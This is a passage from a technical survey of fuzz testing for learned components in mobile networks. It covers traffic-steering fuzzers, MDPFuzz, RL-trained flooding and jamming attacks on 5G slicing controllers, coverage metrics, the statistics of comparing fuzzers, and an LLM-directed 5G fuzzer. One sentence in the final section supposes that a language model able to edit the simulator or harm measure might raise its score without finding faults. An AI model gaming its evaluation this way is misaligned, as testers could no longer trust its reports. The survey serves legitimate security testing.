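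Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues approximate a phone's throughput as $B\log_2(1+\text{SINR})$, where $B$ is the bandwidth and SINR is the ratio of signal to interference plus noise. As written, the formula gives every phone the cell's full 13.68 MHz bandwidth, however many others share it. A phone then reaches 10 Mb/s at an SINR of −1.8 dB. If six phones shared the cell equally, each would need about 13 dB for the same rate. A simulator that ignores sharing would miss much of the harm from crowding, which is one of the main things a steering policy should prevent.

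Blending can also break up crowds because of how the phones are numbered. Suppose two parents each have 20 phones at cell 1 and 20 at cell 2, but phones 1–20 are at cell 1 in one parent and at cell 2 in the other. Both parents describe the same situation, but blending their coordinates scatters the child's phones. A tester can avoid this by encoding the centre and size of each crowd instead of individual positions.

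The mutation scale must suit each variable. The published setting, $\sigma = 50$, is given without a unit. If it is a standard deviation in metres, it is half the usual distance between neighbouring sites, which is a large jump for a phone. If it were applied to a cell load between 0 and 1, it would nearly always give an impossible value.

None of the three objectives measures regret, so the search can also waste time on networks in which no policy could do well.

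### The experiment and its results

The team ran the fuzzer in Sionna with seven cells, normally 100 metres apart, and 40 phones moving at 1 to 5 metres per second. They tested five steering policies:

- **A3 rule:** hands a phone over when a neighbouring cell has been 3 dB stronger for 160 milliseconds.
- **Utility rule:** picks the cell with the highest weighted sum of signal quality, spare capacity and data rate.
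- **Load-aware rule:** prefers lightly loaded cells with an acceptable signal.
- **Random:** assigns phones to cells at random.
- **Learned policy:** uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning.

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each decision, it updates the estimate with the reward $r$ and the best estimate for the next state $s'$:

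$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

The learning rate $\eta$ was 0.3, and the discount $\gamma$ for future rewards was 0.9. If the old estimate is 10, the reward is 2 and the best next estimate is 10, the new estimate is $0.7\times10+0.3\times(2+9)=10.3$. The reward increased with throughput and fairness and decreased with handovers.

Two of the six scenarios were calm, with steady movement or a high but even load. The other four had crowded cells, a failed cell, strong interference, or crowding combined with a partial outage. Each method tested every policy ten times in each scenario, for 300 runs with the fuzzer and 300 with fixed network configurations, which the team calls traditional testing. The second-to-last row of the table is calculated from the totals.

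| Policy | Failures, fuzzer | Failures, fixed scenarios | Critical, fuzzer | Critical, fixed scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 rule | 1,791 | 913 | 3 | 0 |
| Utility rule | 1,539 | 895 | 87 | 0 |
| Learned policy | 2,348 | 2,481 | 106 | 189 |
| Load-aware and random, combined | 2,529 | 1,823 | 4 | 0 |
| **All five** | **8,207** | **6,112** | **200** | **189** |

Overall, the fuzzer found 34.3% more failures and 5.8% more critical ones. On the four policies without learning, it found 61% more failures, and 94 critical ones against none. On the learned policy, which is the most relevant comparison for anyone testing learned components, it found 44% fewer critical failures and 5.4% fewer failures in total, though the difference in total failures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.829).

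### Which policy failed most

Among the policies that Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues report separately, the learned policy failed most often. With both methods combined, it failed 4,829 times, compared with 2,704 for the A3 rule and 2,434 for the utility rule. These counts contradict their conclusion that rule-based policies are more prone to failure than adaptive learning agents. The fuzzer improved most on the fixed scenarios when testing the A3 rule, but that improvement does not measure how often the rule failed.

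In the fixed scenarios, the learned policy failed even more often than random assignment, since the random and load-aware policies together had only 1,823 failures. The agent may have been badly trained. It may also still have been exploring during the tests, because Q-learning deliberately makes some choices at random, here starting at 10% and falling to 1%. Results from one agent with a lookup table are weak evidence about steering policies that use large neural networks.

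The number of failures per run suggests another explanation. Each policy had 60 runs per method. In the fixed scenarios, the A3 rule averaged 15.2 failures per run, the utility rule 14.9 and the remaining two policies 15.2. The paper mentions 15 iterations per trial, so these policies may have broken one threshold in nearly every iteration. If each iteration checks all three thresholds, a run can record at most 45 failures. The learned policy averaged 41.4, so the fuzzer could have found few more. This is only an inference from the totals, but it shows why a tester should count distinct failing situations rather than every broken threshold.

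The type of scenario also made little difference. The fixed tests averaged 21.70 failures per run with steady movement, 21.52 with strong interference and 16.14 with crowding and outages. Steady movement caused about as many failures as strong interference, so the thresholds may be too strict. For example, a phone moving at 5 metres per second covers 300 metres a minute and can pass three cells, so correct handovers alone could bring it close to the limit of three.

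To compare the five policies fairly, a tester could save the worst situations found for each and replay them on all five. If only one policy fails in a situation, that is good evidence against it.

### The critical failures

The paper counts a failure as critical when more than three of the 40 phones switch back and forth between cells. This definition leaves out cases where phones stay on one cell and get almost no data. It also favours the A3 rule, whose 3 dB margin and 160-millisecond delay exist to prevent such switching.

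According to the paper, this threshold replaced "initially conservative criteria" to give the comparison enough statistical power. Changing the criterion can affect which method performs better, so it is better to set it before the experiment. One chart in the paper shows 54 critical failures for the fuzzer and 92 for the fixed scenarios, with overall totals of 4,086 and 3,867. The chart cannot describe the same results as the table above, because the three separately reported policies alone exceed those totals, with 5,678 and 4,289 failures. It may come from an earlier version of the experiment. The paper's text also gives a combined total of 14,223, but 8,207 and 6,112 add up to 14,319.

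Two statistical tests gave very different results for the critical failures. A t-test, which compares the average number per run, gave p = 0.373, so there was no convincing difference between 0.67 and 0.63. The published averages and standard deviations reproduce this value only for a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in one direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.75. The Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the runs, gave p = 0.002 in the fuzzer's favour.

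Both results can be correct. All 189 critical failures in the fixed scenarios came from the learned policy, so they occurred in at most 60 of the 300 runs. The fuzzer's critical failures were spread over several policies, so more of its runs probably contained at least one. The Mann–Whitney test can detect that difference even though the average number per run was nearly the same. Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues prefer this test because a few runs had very high counts. Their choice is reasonable, but the result supports the claim that the fuzzer found critical failures in more runs, not that it found 5.8% more of them.

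### Whether both methods had the same budget

A search that runs more simulations will usually find more failures, even if the simulations are poorly chosen. The paper's settings imply about 1,000 simulations for each fuzzer search, but it does not state whether the fixed scenarios got the same number. It describes the fixed scenarios as deterministic tests, which would find nothing new when repeated, but it also plots their progress over successive generations and in one place seems to call them random testing.

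The fuzzer reached 90% of its own best result at generation 9, compared with generation 12 for the fixed scenarios. This does not establish which method needed fewer simulations, because the two may have run different numbers of simulations per generation.

A better baseline would draw 1,000 random networks for each policy and scenario and simulate them for as long as the fuzzer's candidates. If the fuzzer still found more distinct failures, evolution would explain the difference. The study shows that varying the network exposes failures that fixed scenarios miss, at least in policies without learning. It does not show that a genetic algorithm finds more of these failures than random sampling would.

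### Fuzzing a sequence of decisions

Some failures develop over many decisions. Suppose a steering policy receives load reports one interval late. It sends 20 phones to an empty cell, then sends them back when a report shows that the cell is full, and may repeat this indefinitely. Each decision looks sensible given the latest report, so a test of single inputs would miss the failure.

Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process. At each step, the controller observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends on the current state and the action. Pang and colleagues built MDPFuzz to test any controller of this kind without access to its parameters. It changes only the starting state, because changing a later state could create a sequence that the environment would never produce. For a steering policy, the starting state could include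 the phones' positions and speeds and the load on each cell.

MDPFuzz first samples starting states and measures how sensitive the controller is to a small change $\Delta s$ in each:

$$E = \frac{|r-r_\Delta|}{\|\Delta s\|},$$

where $r$ and $r_\Delta$ are the total rewards without and with the change. If moving a phone by 2 metres lowers the total reward from 100 to 88, the sensitivity is 6. The fuzzer picks starting states in proportion to this number, so among three states with sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, it picks the first 60% of the time. It then mutates the chosen state, runs the controller and records any failure. If there is none, it keeps the mutated state for further use when the total reward has fallen or the resulting sequence is unfamiliar.

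To measure how familiar a sequence is, MDPFuzz estimates its probability density from the sequences seen so far:

$$p(s_0)\times\frac{p(s_0,s_1)}{p(s_0)}\times\frac{p(s_1,s_2)}{p(s_1)}\times\cdots$$

Each fraction describes how common it is for one state to follow another. For example, a cell's load could often be 20% and often be 90%, but a jump from one to the other in a single step might be rare, which would give the sequence a low density. Calculating the density took 0.25 seconds, while comparing a new sequence with 1,000 stored ones took 54 seconds. In 12-hour runs on five models for driving, flying and games, MDPFuzz found 598 sequences that ended in failure.

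Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious errors in the original code. In one test problem, the code saved each run's final state instead of its starting state, so later tests began where earlier ones had ended. They rewrote the fuzzer and gave each method 5,000 tests on seven problems. MDPFuzz found more faults than random testing on six of them. However, a simpler version that ignored familiarity and kept only mutations that lowered the reward found at least as many faults as MDPFuzz on every problem. Calculating the densities also more than doubled the total running time on all but one problem.

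*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared a corrected MDPFuzz with four later fuzzers and random testing. Each method had 12 hours on the same hardware for each of three problems: driving a weak car up a hill, walking on two legs over rough ground, and driving in a simulated city. A failure counted only if an independently trained controller succeeded from the same starting state, which excludes most impossible situations.

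| Method | What guides the search | Hill | Walking | City driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Nothing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | Falling reward and sensitivity | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | Failures with different behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | A generative model of normal situations | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | Situations that a predictor finds surprising | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
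| SeqDivFuzz | Sequences unlike earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing came second on the two simpler problems, mainly because it spent no time choosing tests. On the walking problem, it ran about 445,000 tests while SeqDivFuzz ran 7,400. In city driving, every method ran only about 2,000 tests, or about one every 20 seconds, and three of the five guided fuzzers beat random testing. A detailed network simulation can be just as slow, so guidance may be worth the extra time there too.

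A fuzzer can find many failures that are nearly the same. Kang and colleagues counted two failures as different if the starting state or the path to the failure differed even slightly. When they grouped the failures by behaviour, MDPFuzz's 291 city-driving failures formed only two groups, while the 157 from random testing formed about six. Different fuzzers rarely found failures from the same starting states, so running two may reveal more than running one for twice as long.

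Changing only the starting state is too restrictive for some network tests, because users arrive and cells fail while the controller is running. A tester can instead encode a timetable in which, for example, cell 3 fails at 20 seconds and recovers at 35, and 15 phones arrive at 40. *CC-Fuzz* (Ray and Seshan, 2022) evolved whole traces of network conditions and competing traffic to test congestion control. It found two problems that a snapshot of the network would not have revealed. One was a bug that makes the BBR algorithm stall permanently, and the other was a known attack in which a small amount of well-timed traffic slows other connections.

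### Learning to overload a slicing controller

A tester that uses reinforcement learning can choose each disturbance after seeing how the controller responded to the last, rather than following a timetable fixed in advance. Tang and colleagues proposed a scheduler test of this kind. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Flooding Attacks on 5G Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2021) gives a detailed example, in which an attacker learns to send fake requests to a controller that divides capacity among slices.

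Each request asks for some resource blocks, processing power and transmit power for a limited time, and carries a weight from 1 to 5 for its priority. The controller earns the weight of each request that it serves. Both sides use Q-learning:

| | Slicing controller | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| State | Free blocks, transmit power and processing power | Free blocks, measured over the air |
| Action | Serve a request and assign resources to it | Request a certain number of blocks, or make no request |
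| Reward | Weight of the served request | Number of fake requests served |

The attacker has to compromise on how many blocks to request, because the controller may reject a request for many, while a request for few leaves capacity for real users. The attacker always claims the highest weight and asks for as little processing and transmit power as possible, so that a shortage of either doesn't cause a rejection.

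In the simulation, three real users and the attacker each sent an average of 0.5 requests per time slot, competing for 11 blocks. The simulation ran for 10,000 slots, and these are the rewards from the last 1,000:

| Attack | Total reward | Reward from real requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,783 | 1,783 |
| Random number of blocks | 1,905 | 1,630 |
| Always one block | 2,769 | 614 |
| Learned | 2,593 | 523 |

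The learned attack cut the reward from real requests by 71%, but the total reward rose by 45% because the controller also earned rewards for serving fake requests. An operator who monitored only the total would think the network had improved. In a test, the harness can identify the fake requests, so the oracle can count the real ones separately.

Always asking for one block did 93% as much damage as the learned attack and needed no training. A tester should therefore try simple fixed strategies before training an attacker, and use them as a baseline afterwards.

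The one-block attack also suggests that the controller contributed to the damage. At 0.5 requests per slot, each lasting up to 10 slots, the fake requests could occupy at most five of the 11 blocks on average. At the average duration of 5.5 slots, they would occupy fewer than three. Yet the real users lost 66% of their reward. Shi and Sagduyu explain that a controller that plans ahead tends to refuse low-weight requests when it expects high-weight ones, and under attack many of the high-weight requests are fake.

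Controllers without learning were vulnerable too. Under the learned attack, first come, first served lost 70% of its real reward, and random selection lost 63%. A greedy rule that considers only the current reward lost 54%. It earned less than the learned controller when there was no attack (1,422 against 1,786) but more during the attack (653 against 523). A tester can run such a rule on the same requests to see how much of the loss comes from the controller's planning and how much from the flood.

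The size of the effect depends on the attacker's share of the requests. Real users lost 24% of their reward when the attacker sent 0.2 fake requests per slot instead of 0.5, and 46% when there were 50 real users instead of three. The attacker did not need precise measurements, since errors of up to 20% in detecting free blocks changed real users' reward by at most about 7%.

The assumption about weights is harder to accept. An attacker who always claims the highest priority is easy to detect, and a network may not let phones choose their own priority. When the fake requests had random weights from 1 to 5, like those of the real users, the loss fell from 71% to 35%. If an operator ties priority to the subscription, 35% is probably the better estimate for an attacker with ordinary subscriptions.

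*How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who jams resource blocks within an energy budget. Jamming makes requests fail after the controller has accepted them, which distorts the rewards it learns from. The attacker trains a surrogate model to choose which blocks to jam, and this did much more damage than jamming at random or planning only one step ahead. The paper measures both the lost reward and the time the controller took to recover, since a controller that keeps learning can go on making bad decisions after the jamming stops.

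## Guiding the search, comparing fuzzers and deciding when to stop

A fuzzer can try only a tiny share of all possible inputs, so it needs a signal that shows which ones to vary further. The searches described so far mostly used the damage itself as this signal, such as falling throughput or a lower reward. Ordinary fuzzers seldom can, because a program often behaves normally until it crashes, so they rely on code coverage.

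### Why code coverage gives no guidance

A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a collection of inputs, called a corpus. It picks one, changes it at random, runs the program on it, and keeps the changed input if the program executed code that no earlier input had reached. Suppose a program crashes only when one byte of a message is 7 and the next is 3. Guessing both bytes at once takes 65,536 attempts on average. If the program checks the bytes one after the other, the fuzzer can keep the first message that passes the first check and then work on the second byte, so it needs about 256 attempts for each byte, or 512 in all.

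A neural network has no such intermediate steps. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, point out that it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and that many of the branches in the underlying software depend on the size of the matrices, not on the numbers in them. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, tested 15 networks and found that ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code in all of them. After that, a fuzzer guided by code coverage would get no new information from further inputs.

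### Neuron coverage, novelty and operating conditions

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, neuron coverage is

$$\text{NC}(T)=\frac{\left|\{n\in N:\ \max_{x\in T}\text{out}(n,x)>t\}\right|}{|N|},$$

where $\text{out}(n,x)$ is the neuron's output for input $x$, scaled to run from 0 to 1 within its layer, and $t$ is a threshold. Here are three inputs to a beam predictor with one layer of four neurons:

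| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, A and B together cover neurons 1 and 2, or 50% of the neurons. C is the first input to activate both neurons strongly at once, but coverage stays at 50%. At a threshold of 0.5, C also covers neuron 3, and coverage rises to 75%.

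The threshold matters as much on real networks. At 0.75, the ten inputs in the *DeepXplore* experiment covered between 0.3% and 33% of the neurons, and all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered only 58% to 84%. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 such images activate nearly every neuron of a digit classifier if any positive output counts as activation. Coverage measured that way is of little use to a fuzzer that will try thousands of inputs, because the first 25 can leave almost no neurons to cover.

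Their own tool, TensorFuzz, treats all the activations as one point in space. It keeps an input if the point lies more than a distance $L$ from every stored point. In the example above, C is 0.85 from A and 0.83 from B, so with $L=0.5$ the fuzzer would keep it. The tester has to tune $L$, because a very small value makes almost everything look new.

Odena and Goodfellow tried this on a digit classifier to which they had deliberately added unsafe arithmetic. TensorFuzz found inputs that produced undefined numbers in all ten runs, while random search found none in 100,000 samples per run. Gradient attacks help little with this kind of fault, since no gradient leads towards an undefined number. In another test, they cut a network's numbers from 32 bits to 16, as a vendor might do to fit a model into a phone. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer found disagreements near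 70% of the images it started from, and random search with the same number of mutations found no new ones. However, the fuzzer could change each pixel by up to 0.4, which is a large change if pixels run from 0 to 1.

A tester can also ignore the network's internals and count the operating conditions that the tests have covered. Combinatorial testing, which *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes among other methods, chooses a small set of tests that includes every combination of, say, two conditions. Four conditions with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine tests include every pair:

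| Test | Load | Users | Failed cells | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Walking | 0 | Low |
| 2 | Low | Cycling | 1 | Medium |
| 3 | Low | Driving | 2 | High |
| 4 | Medium | Walking | 1 | High |
| 5 | Medium | Cycling | 2 | Low |
| 6 | Medium | Driving | 0 | Medium |
| 7 | High | Walking | 2 | Medium |
| 8 | High | Cycling | 0 | High |
| 9 | High | Driving | 1 | Low |

The nine tests still miss two thirds of the three-way combinations, such as high load with driving users and two failed cells. But an engineer can read the gaps from the table, which is impossible with a list of inactive neurons.

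### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran the largest experiment on this question. They added a term to the PGD and C&W attacks that raises neuron coverage by rewarding more varied activations. They used the modified attacks to generate 2,095 test suites, more than 200,000 images in total, for eight image-recognition and driving models. They then checked whether higher-coverage suites were better in three respects, with 64 results for each.

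| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs that fool the model | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Realism of the inputs | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread over the possible outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The method may partly explain the first result. An attack that has to raise coverage as well as the model's error has less freedom to raise the error, so it will likely succeed less often whether or not coverage is useful. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage (NC) the objective of a search, but write that "we do not claim that NC is useless".

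Other studies reach similar conclusions without that complication. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier tools probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, not because they reached high coverage. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) drew random sets of test images and correlated several measures with the number of distinct faults each set revealed. For neuron coverage, the correlations on two models ranged from −0.22 to 0.29, and most could easily have been due to chance. A measure of how varied the images themselves were had correlations of 0.25 to 0.37, which are higher but still weak. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises a problem that a better coverage formula would not fix. High coverage shows that the tests exercised what the model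 learned in training, but the tests and the training data may lack the same situations.

The first of two replies is that coverage-driven methods find different faults from gradient-based attacks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed that gradient-based attacks find more faults, but retraining a model on their examples did not repair the faults that coverage-driven methods had found. A tester who uses only PGD may therefore miss some faults.

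The other reply is to design a better measure. Neural Coverage (NLC), introduced in 2023, uses the variance of neurons' outputs and the correlations between them. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower NLC. Two tests that give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100, but adding two more with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers avoid this by counting only tests that raise the value, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.4%. NLC also has no maximum, so it cannot show when testing is complete. Kim and colleagues accept that it may still be useful for steering an automatic test generator.

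These experiments used models for images and driving, so nobody knows how well such measures would work on a beam predictor. On present evidence, a tester can use coverage to choose where a search starts, but should then choose inputs by how much harm they cause. FalsifyAI, a tool that the 2025 survey describes, works this way on control systems that contain neural networks. An outer loop picks starting points that add coverage. From each one, an inner loop searches for inputs that reduce the margin by which the system meets a written requirement. If every phone must get 10 Mb/s and the slowest gets 14 Mb/s, the margin is 4 Mb/s, and a negative margin is a failure.

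### Counting causes instead of failing states

In the steering example with three cells, the learned policy sends two phones to the distant cell B even though cell C is close and working. Moving either phone by a metre gives a new failing state with the same mistake. A fuzzer can produce 1,000 of these states in one search, but they count as one finding.

Protocol fuzzers can sort crashes by the error message in the device's log, which often names a file and line number. A machine-learning model's bad decision produces no such message, so the tester has to group failures by similarity. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* describes each misclassified image by its visual features, its correct label and the model's wrong label, then runs a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions. For one digit classifier, 1,215 errors formed 85 clusters, and another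 58 errors didn't fit into any cluster.

To check that a cluster had one cause, the study retrained a model on 85% of the cluster's images and tested it on the other 15%. In ten large clusters from one model, the retrained versions got an average of 67% of the held-out images right, compared with 28% of the images in other clusters. The original model had got all of these images wrong. The clusters therefore separate failures by cause to some extent, but the improvement on other clusters suggests that some of them share a cause.

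For a steering policy, useful features would be the load on each cell, the signal strengths of the affected phones, the policy's decision and the best available one. Two steps make the groups cleaner:

1. Before grouping, return each condition in the failing state to its normal value, one at a time, and keep the change if the failure remains. This removes details that have nothing to do with the cause.
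2. After grouping, correct the suspected cause and rerun the whole group. If the policy was using an outdated load report, for example, supplying the current one should make most of the failures disappear.

The number of groups depends on the clustering settings, so a tester comparing two fuzzers should pool the failures from both, cluster them once, and count the groups each fuzzer reached.

Diversity is also easy to measure badly. Pei and colleagues found that adding neuron coverage to their search gave fewer failing inputs (776 against 871 in one experiment) but more diverse ones. They measured diversity as the average distance between each failing image and the image it came from, which is the size of the change. Large changes can all trigger the same fault.

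### Comparing two fuzzers fairly

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reviewed 32 papers on fuzzers and found that 17 did not report how many times they had run each one. It recommends comparing against a sensible baseline, using a relevant sample of targets, repeating the runs and applying a statistical test. *SoK* (2024) gives the same advice.

Fuzzers should be compared on the same budget. For learned components, the fairest unit is usually the number of evaluations, counting every call to the simulator or model, including those made to prepare seeds, train surrogates and tune the fuzzer. Running time should also be reported, because a sophisticated fuzzer may spend most of it choosing tests. Papers that say the budgets matched, as Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues do, should give the evaluation counts and running times.

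Random search is the natural baseline. It should draw from the same ranges, follow the same feasibility rules and use the same oracle as the fuzzer. If the fuzzer can raise interference by 20 dB and the random search only by 10 dB, the comparison measures the effect of the wider range rather than the effect of the guidance.

Three runs of each fuzzer are too few to show a significant difference at the usual 0.05 level. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and only two of these put one fuzzer ahead in every comparison. The lowest possible two-sided p-value in the Mann–Whitney test is therefore 0.1, compared with 0.008 for five runs each. The 2018 paper used 30 runs of 24 hours each, and one of its comparisons was still inconclusive.

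Counts of serious failures are often skewed, with many zeros and a few large numbers. Suppose fuzzer A finds nothing in nine runs and 40 failures in the tenth, while fuzzer B finds two in every run. A has the higher average, 4 against 2, but the difference is not significant on a t-test (p = 0.63). B does significantly better on the rank-based Mann–Whitney test (p < 0.001). A tester who can run the fuzzer only once should choose B, but one who can run it 100 times and pool the results may prefer A, provided that its 40 failures are not all the same one.

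A p-value does not show how large a difference is, because enough runs will make even a trivial difference significant. A simple effect size for skewed counts is the probability that a random run of one fuzzer beats a random run of the other, with ties counting half. In this example, B wins 90 of the 100 pairs, so the effect size is 0.9. A value of 0.5 would mean no difference. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* also accepts permutation and bootstrap tests, which don't assume a bell-shaped distribution because they reshuffle or resample the observed results.

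### When no failures turn up

Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asks what a fuzzing campaign guarantees if it finds nothing, and when it is safe to stop. For independent random tests, there is an exact answer. If a share $p$ of network states cause a failure, the probability of 300 tests without one is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible:

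$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The bound for $N$ tests without a failure is about $3/N$, so lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests. If one of the 300 tests fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on what a test represents. An xApp that decides every 100 milliseconds makes 864,000 decisions a day, and 1% of those is 8,640. The tests also have to be independent. Ten snapshots from each of 30 simulations are not 300 independent tests, because consecutive snapshots resemble each other.

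The bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the states. Suppose the policy fails whenever a stadium is full, but only one in 1,000 randomly generated states includes a full stadium. There is a 74% chance that 300 tests will include no full stadium. The bound is still correct for the generator, but it is little help in estimating how often the policy would fail in a network next to a stadium.

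The calculation doesn't hold for guided search, because each test depends on the results of earlier ones and the fuzzer deliberately leaves the normal distribution. If 1% of states fail but all of them lie far from the seeds, a search of 1,000 evaluations may stay in one harmless region and find nothing. Nor does a 40% failure rate in a late generation mean that 40% of ordinary states would fail. A tester can instead treat each complete search as one test, if each starts from independent random seeds. After twenty searches without a failure, the calculation gives at most a 14% chance that another search with the same fuzzer would find one, a bound that depends on the fuzzer as well as the network.

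A low failure rate in random tests also does not mean that a component is safe from a deliberate attacker. The jamming detector in the introduction raises an alarm when a weighted sum is above zero. Random changes typically moved that sum by 0.16, while changes of the same size with signs chosen to lower the sum reduced it by 5. If a jammed signal gives a sum of 2, random changes would practically never suppress the alarm, even in billions of tests, but the attacker would succeed every time.

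### Estimating what remains undiscovered

A tester who has found some failures may want to know how many kinds are left to find. *STADS* (2018) borrows methods from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of unseen species from how often they have observed the known ones. If they have seen many species only once, there are probably more to find.

Suppose 1,000 random network states reveal six groups of failures, which occur 40, 12, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Three groups have occurred exactly once, so the probability that the next test reveals a new group is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. A standard estimate of the number of unseen groups, where $f_1$ groups have occurred once and $f_2$ twice, is

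$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=\frac{3^2}{2\times1}=4.5.$$

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects a similar use of ecology for fuzzing, on the grounds that nobody can be sure when two failing tests have the same cause and that a fuzzer's tests are not independent. Random sampling makes the tests independent, but it doesn't show which failures share a cause. If the three single failures in the example share one cause, no group has occurred exactly once, and both estimates drop to zero. A tester should therefore recalculate the estimates with stricter and looser grouping, and distrust them if they change this much.

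Seeded faults give another estimate that also works when the search is guided. The tester makes faulty copies of the component, for instance by training a steering policy with one cell's load or the handover penalty left out, and checks how many the fuzzer exposes. If it exposes 15 of 20 seeded faults and has found six real ones, there may be about eight real faults in total. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as seeded ones. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) defends artificial faults as realistic, but calls the number that survive testing an ordinal measure of the defects left, which means it can rank two test campaigns but can't give a reliable count.

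A tester could stop each guided search after, say, 500 evaluations without a new group, restart it from other seeds until the budget runs out, and reserve at least 300 random tests for the bound. Measuring resistance to an attacker requires a separate test with the strongest white-box attack available.

### A language model that directs the fuzzing

In all the fuzzers discussed so far, people wrote the search strategy beforehand. *5UGUE* (Hua, Udeshi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a large language model to direct the search for crashes in 5G phones. A software radio acts as a malicious base station, and the model selects which messages to corrupt and how.

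The model writes each test case as a short program that specifies a packet type, a byte position and a new value. The test harness runs the program against a real phone, and the phone's log shows whether the modem crashed. The model then uses the result to plan the next test. It can also search the web, read research papers, inspect recorded packets and keep notes. To keep it from repeating itself, fixed rules require it to label every test with one of eight kinds of mutation, use the same kind at most three times in a row, and reconsider its strategy after five tests without a crash or a new protocol state.

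The baseline was 5Ghoul, the evolutionary protocol fuzzer described at the start. Each system ran five times on each of five phones. 5Ghoul ran for 150 minutes and 5UGUE for 60 turns, which averaged less than 105 minutes on each phone. 5UGUE caused an average of 21 crashes per run, 17.5 times as many as 5Ghoul's 1.2.

That figure counts repeats of the same crash. 5UGUE averaged only 4.48 distinct crashes per run. Counting the best run of each system on each phone, 5UGUE found 31 distinct crashes and the other system found 6, a ratio of 5.2. Across all experiments 5UGUE found 46 distinct crashes. The manufacturers had already received reports of 44 of them, and the other two were new and serious.

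Unlike 5Ghoul, 5UGUE could also read published attack code, including 5Ghoul's own. On the phone with the most public documentation, 19.4 of its 32.2 crashes per run were already public. When Hua and colleagues blocked the main sources, the unchanged strategy caused a crash in only one of five runs. After they studied that run and rewrote the instructions, 5UGUE averaged 17.4 crashes and 2.8 distinct ones on the same phone, although two of five runs found nothing. 5Ghoul averaged 1.4 and 0.6 on that phone, so 5UGUE's advantage does not come only from looking up known attacks. A fairer baseline would give 5Ghoul the published attacks as seeds. Another would choose packets, positions and values at random through the same harness.

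The number of crashes found depended more on the choice of model than on its price. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 averaged 35.8 crashes at $4.39 per run, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 5.8 at $6.28. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the main comparison, cost $21.98 per run.

### Turning it towards bad decisions

The loop of planning, testing and revising would suit a traffic-steering policy too, but most of the parts around it would have to change.

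| Part | 5UGUE | A version for bad decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Test case | Packet type, byte position, new value | User positions, loads, outages or false reports, within feasibility rules |
| Target | A phone's modem | A controller connected to a simulated or emulated network |
| Oracle | Crash message in the log | Regret or another measure of harm |
| Feedback to the model | Crash details, new protocol states | The decision, a better one, and the service each phone received |
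| Counting | Distinct crash messages | Groups of failures with one cause |

The language model should not control the oracle, because a model that could edit the simulator or the harm measure might raise its score without finding a fault. 5UGUE already prevents the model from accessing its list of distinct crashes.

Speed would be another difficulty. On the best-documented phone, 5UGUE ran about one test a minute. That rate is acceptable on radio equipment, but a genetic algorithm could run 60 one-second simulations in the same time. The language model would probably do better to choose the scenario and the objective, start a conventional search as one of its tools, and examine the groups of failures the search returns.

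No published tool seems to use a language model in this way on a mobile network's learned components. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning-Based Fuzzer for 5G RRC Security Evaluation* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, uses Q-learning to choose how to alter control messages, but measures the result by the base station's processor load and thread count. The traffic-steering fuzzer described earlier does look for bad decisions, but it doesn't use a language model.

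## Repairing a component and testing it again

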